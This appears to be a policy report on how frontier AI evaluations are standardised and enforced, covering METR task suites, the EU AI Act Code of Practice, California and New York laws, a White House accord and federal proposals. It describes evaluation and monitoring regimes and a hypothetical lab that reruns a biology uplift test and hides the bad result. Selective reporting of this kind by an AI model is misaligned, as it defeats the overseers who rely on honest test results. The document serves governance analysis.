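A standard will last longer if it regulates how people test instead of naming a benchmark and a pass mark. According to Ryan, Anthropic's three priorities are defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. None of these is tied to a particular model or score, so evaluators could have followed them both before and after FrontierMath became saturated.

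Process rules do not ensure that labs' scores can be compared, because two labs could follow all three priorities and still choose different tasks. These rules also do not determine how safe a system must be.

A standard can fix the question and let evaluators replace the tasks as systems change. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Its five tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in judging arguments. The next evaluator can ask the same question with harder tasks, and readers can compare the conclusions even if they cannot compare the scores.

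A process rule can also define when a test is no longer adequate. It could prohibit developers from citing a low score as evidence of safety once someone has shown that better elicitation raises it substantially. It could also require a harder test once any model scores above 90%. That threshold would be arbitrary, but everyone would know it in advance, and a developer could not retire a test just because a rival was scoring higher.

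### Versions and private questions

When evaluators replace tasks, new results can't be compared with old ones unless older models are rerun. When METR introduced version 1.1 of its suite, it changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy exploits, switched to different testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Its public tracker lists results from versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately, so readers can see which version produced each result.

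Re-estimating older models takes time that METR could spend on new ones. METR usually does about 1,000 runs per model, so re-estimating 14 models would require about 14,000 runs, and it already skips some releases because its capacity is limited. Developers also withdraw old models from service, and outside evaluators can't rerun them after that. A standard could require developers to keep a few older models available to evaluators.

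Each edition of a standard needs a version number. Otherwise, a company that claims to follow "the standard" could mean an edition that its rivals abandoned a year earlier. Frequent new editions create some uncertainty, since a lab might start a test under one edition and publish the results under another. A rule that labs follow the edition in force on the first day of testing through to publication would prevent most disputes over which edition applies.

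Private and regularly refreshed questions reduce contamination, but outsiders cannot check private questions for errors. FrontierMath kept its problems mostly private, and its errors were widespread until Epoch corrected them. SWE-bench Verified was public, so OpenAI and others could inspect its faults, but its problems also got into training data. A compromise is to publish each set of questions when a new one replaces it. Outsiders would then find errors late, but still in time to correct the published results.

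Evaluators can reuse some questions from one test set in the next to help compare scores between them. If 20 of every 100 questions stay the same, a change in the score on those 20 can show whether the new set is harder or the model is better. But the repeated questions are the most likely to leak, and with 20 of them, a single answer changes the score on that group by five percentage points.

### Expiry dates and retesting

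OpenAI writes in its account of alignment testing that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Giving each test result an expiry date would turn this into a rule. If a group thinks a result becomes unreliable after task length grows eightfold, the result should expire after three doublings, which is 12 months if task length doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven months.

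Choosing an expiry date for a standard requires a forecast of AI progress. Suppose a standards body had set a one-year expiry in October 2025, based on Anthropic's progress up to then. If METR's central estimate is right, the company made as much progress before the expiry date as would have taken about two years at the earlier rate.

Test results should expire automatically so that companies have to repeat the tests, but a rule should stay in force until its replacement takes effect. If the rule expired first, companies would have nothing to follow, and those that disliked it would have a reason to delay the next one.

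Standards can specify events that trigger retesting, which doesn't require predicting how systems will change. These events could include a new model, a different harness, access to new tools or a serious incident. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life because systems can perform differently in the real world than in controlled conditions.

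Companies could try to avoid retesting by keeping each update just below the threshold that requires it. If a rule required retesting whenever an update raised a system's score on some index by 20%, a company could double the score through five updates of 15% each without retesting (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). The rule should therefore measure change since the last full evaluation, not since the last update.

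Triggers also make evaluators' work less predictable. A lab that releases a model every two months would need six evaluations a year. AEF-1 often calls for 20 business days per evaluation, so one team would spend 120 days on that lab, almost half its working year. METR had ten business days of access for Claude Opus 5.5. Running a short screening test after each change, and a full evaluation only if the screen finds a large difference, would save time but might miss an ability the screen did not cover.

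### Drafts that become standards

NIST's "Zero Draft" project is meant to shorten the early stage of writing standards. NIST writes a preliminary text, collects comments and passes it to formal standards bodies as a starting draft. The Frontier Model Forum wants NIST's draft on AI testing to go to the ISO committee on AI, with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose systems.

Evaluators can use such a draft while the committee works on the final version, but the committee may change requirements that companies have already paid to meet. Companies could also influence the standard through the draft, since the Forum recommends that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports. NIST could limit this influence by publishing the reasons for each requirement and recording which alternatives it rejected.

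A formal standard could require evaluators to use a current test, disclose its version and repeat it after specified changes. It could leave the tasks and scoring rules to a technical annex that specialists update every few months. The standard could then last for years, but much of the power to decide what counts as adequate testing would move to those specialists, so they would need the same protection from conflicts of interest as the committee that wrote the standard.

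## What makes an evaluation norm binding?

Even if specialists keep a standard up to date, a lab loses nothing by ignoring it unless someone notices the breach and can respond. A binding norm therefore needs a way to detect violations, someone to rule on them, and a consequence. The usual ways of making a norm binding meet these needs differently.

| Source of force | Who detects a breach | Who decides | What the violator loses |
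|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Journalists, rivals and users | Readers and customers | Reputation, perhaps sales |
| Membership or purchase | The organisation or buyer | The same organisation or buyer | Membership, a listing or a sale |
| Contract | The other party | A court or arbitrator | Damages, or the benefits of the contract |
| Liability | Injured people and their lawyers | A court | Compensation |
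| Audit duty | The auditor | Usually a regulator | A clean report, then a fine |
| Power to block | A regulator or its evaluators | An agency or a court | The release itself |

Publicity takes the fewest resources, but it works only on what outsiders can see. Forlini could find OpenAI's edits because archived copies of the launch post existed, but people outside a lab won't notice that a test is missing if they never knew about it. Organizations that set conditions for membership or purchase can detect more because they can demand evidence first, as Arena does when it asks for written confirmation that a company will release the model it tested. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could also demand evidence if its founders let it expel members.

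An evaluator with a contract can sue over a broken promise of access, but the public usually cannot. If OpenAI and Transluce agreed to drop a clause about publication, readers who had relied on it would have no claim.

Liability applies only after someone suffers harm, but it is unusually good at exposing hidden evidence. In an American lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can demand internal records, including tests the company never published. The policy writer Dean Ball relied on liability law in his 2025 Hyperdimensional proposal, *Be It Enacted*. He argued that courts already apply the common law to AI, so Congress needed to add only transparency duties and a three-year limit on some kinds of state AI law. Liability works less well against catastrophes, because a company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage.

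An auditor can look for problems before anyone gets hurt, but normally has to leave punishment to a regulator. Blocking a release is the hardest sanction for a lab to treat as a business expense, but it also does the most damage if the regulator is wrong.

The US government seems to have used this power without a published rule. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had written that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, labs faced the strongest sanction in the table with no norm they could follow to avoid it.

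### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest penalties of the laws now in force on frontier evaluations. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with protocols that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents.

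The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show this by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

Signatories promise to evaluate each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and to elicit a model's abilities as strongly as a realistic attacker could. They also have to give evaluators enough access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code's example of adequate time is at least 20 business days, the same figure as in AEF-1, but the Code doesn't set this as a minimum.

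The Code also goes further than the Act on outside testing. Its signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception may matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. It could also reward a lab that offers terms no good evaluator would accept, so the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, would need to ask why the search failed.

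By the time a signatory releases a model, it must send the AI Office a report with its evaluation results and its reasons for releasing the model. It can delay the report by up to 15 business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report. The public may see only a summary.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a dangerous model could be on sale before the Commission has read the report.

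The Commission also depends heavily on what companies choose to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly to blame, since that scope depends on how a serious incident is defined. Both events happened before the Commission could impose fines.

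### What the American states require

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part (DLA Piper, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where developers report directly to regulators.

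SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator. An August 2025 draft had a section on independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but legislators removed it before the bill passed. They kept a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

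| Law or bill | What it requires on evaluation or audit | When | Does it make developers use an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a risk framework and the results of risk assessments | Since January 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 | Lets verification organisations seek official status | Enacted September 2026 | No |
| California AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it in 2025 | AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which takes reports of misconduct by auditors | From January 2027 | No |
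| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit by a financially independent auditor | From 2028 | Yes |

Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers, so New York will have dedicated staff to look for problems.

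The two California measures on auditors would complement the Illinois law better than they complement SB 53. A register of auditors helps a company that has to hire one, and a complaints system gives people somewhere to report a bad one. California has no general requirement that frontier developers hire an auditor.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has no legal penalties. Donald Trump, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the signatory companies agreed to: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that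 receives the reports.

The accord leaves decisions to a committee of the company's own board, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problem. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no single testing method. The clause on auditors also does not define independence, and one existing arrangement already raises the question. NPR found that Accenture, whose staff evaluate Anthropic from the inside, also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies.

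Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. But IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that, according to the text, "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

The Paris call for AI safety and security, which its supporters signed on 9 November, has a different membership. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories:

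- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- the civil society groups LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this and the White House accord. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris talks, but their countries did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list of participants included no official European Union representative.

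The Paris call's commitments on evaluation go beyond the accord's. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework that draws on the International Network's work, and to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository. Governments also plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

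A repository would make some missing results easier to spot. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the French government's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Anthropic has taken three different positions on federal law in six months.

| | June framework | October draft bill | Amodei's November rules |
|---|---|---|---|
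| Outside evaluation | At least one independent evaluator | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | Compulsory testing by government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
| Who can block a model | A government agency | A federal judge, at the department's request | A government agency |
| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override some of them | Set a federal minimum that states can exceed |

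Under the October draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could remove Illinois's audit duty before it took effect.

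Amodei's five rules of 30 November go much further. The first three cover risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Under the fifth, an agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without the required safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which summarizes the rules from a hostile position, notes that the power to block would cover training and internal use as well as release.

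According to Infocom, he also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules. This would preserve their incentive to look for dangers that the required tests miss. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period, but for 14 days.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the essay but doubted Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, he told readers to judge the company by its lobbying, because the only federal bill it had supported, the October draft, contained little of what Amodei now proposed. Anthropic could answer him by publicly backing a bill that contains all five rules.

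OpenAI published a federal proposal eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified how it would override state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would need. If Congress overrode state laws before settling those details, state duties could disappear before their replacements worked. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that states should keep full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong framework.

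The two main competing bills in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, which would require embedded evaluators, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

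None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. If a bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. Even if all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, thinks narrower measures have a better chance if they are attached to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill.

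### One omitted test under three sets of rules

A hypothetical lab earns €2 billion a year and has signed both the EU Code and the White House accord. Its safety framework calls for extra safeguards if a model raises novices' success at a sensitive biology task by more than 10 percentage points. In the first test, 6 of 40 novices succeed with a search engine and 14 of 40 with the model, a gain of 20 points. Staff change the instructions and rerun the test, and 8 of 40 succeed with the model, a gain of 5 points. The lab reports only the second test, writes that it found no significant increase in risk, and releases the model without the extra safeguards.

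Under the EU rules, the lab should have given the AI Office both results. The omission would probably breach the Act as well as the Code, because the Act requires technical documentation that includes evaluation results. The AI Office could learn of the first test from an external evaluator, from an employee who used its whistleblower channel, or from records it demanded. The Commission would then decide whether the lab had acted intentionally or negligently. It could order the lab to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and could fine the lab up to €60 million.

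In California, the lab might argue that the first test was only a pilot and so did not belong in its report. Its claim that it found no significant increase would be harder to defend, because staff knew of a result that contradicted it. The attorney general has no routine access to unpublished tests, so the violation would probably go undetected unless an employee reported it. A court could then impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but SB 53 gives the state no power to withdraw the model.

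The accord's four layers do not cover publishing evaluation results, so the lab may not have broken the accord. An auditor who checked how the lab had chosen its safeguards might find the first test and tell the board committee. The committee should then have the problem fixed, but nobody would have to tell the public. The Federal Trade Commission might treat the lab's published claim as deceptive, but it would be enforcing consumer law, not the accord.

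If the lab gained €20 million by skipping the safeguards, a single California penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum EU fine would outweigh the gain only if the lab expected at least a one-in-three chance of paying it. The lab might worry more about the power to withdraw the model than about either fine.

### Would binding rules make evaluations worse?

Legislators can write a weak test into law, and it can remain a requirement after it stops being useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules tied to a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may quickly go out of date. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier systems. Legislators would then not have to rewrite the law for each generation of models, but someone would still have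 to decide which tests those companies must run.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement. Their objection applies to voluntary audits too, but a government licence would probably reassure more people than a company's own announcement.

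Penalties can also discourage candour. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments but largely lets them choose the tests. A developer that suspects a test will go badly can avoid an embarrassing disclosure by not running it. The EU Code reduces the incentive to skip tests by requiring developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations and send the full results to a regulator instead of the public.

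Legislators could also penalise honest errors less than concealment. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can often avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly reduce the fine for a lab that corrected its own report before anyone complained, and keep the full fine for one that hid a result.

Amodei replies to those who prefer voluntary pledges that one company backing out can be enough to endanger the public. If each of the accord's six companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promises for a year, the chance that all six would do so would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. This risk matters most for dangers that one careless lab could create alone. A voluntary reporting norm can still be useful after a company leaves, because one lab's misleading scores do less to undermine its rivals' honest ones.

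Pledges also leave evaluators to bargain for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

The argument against writing specific tests into law is much weaker against a law that punishes deception. Legislators can forbid a lab from hiding the result of a test it has already run without knowing which biology test is best. That rule would apply to the invented lab's 20-point result today, and to results from whatever test replaces the current one.
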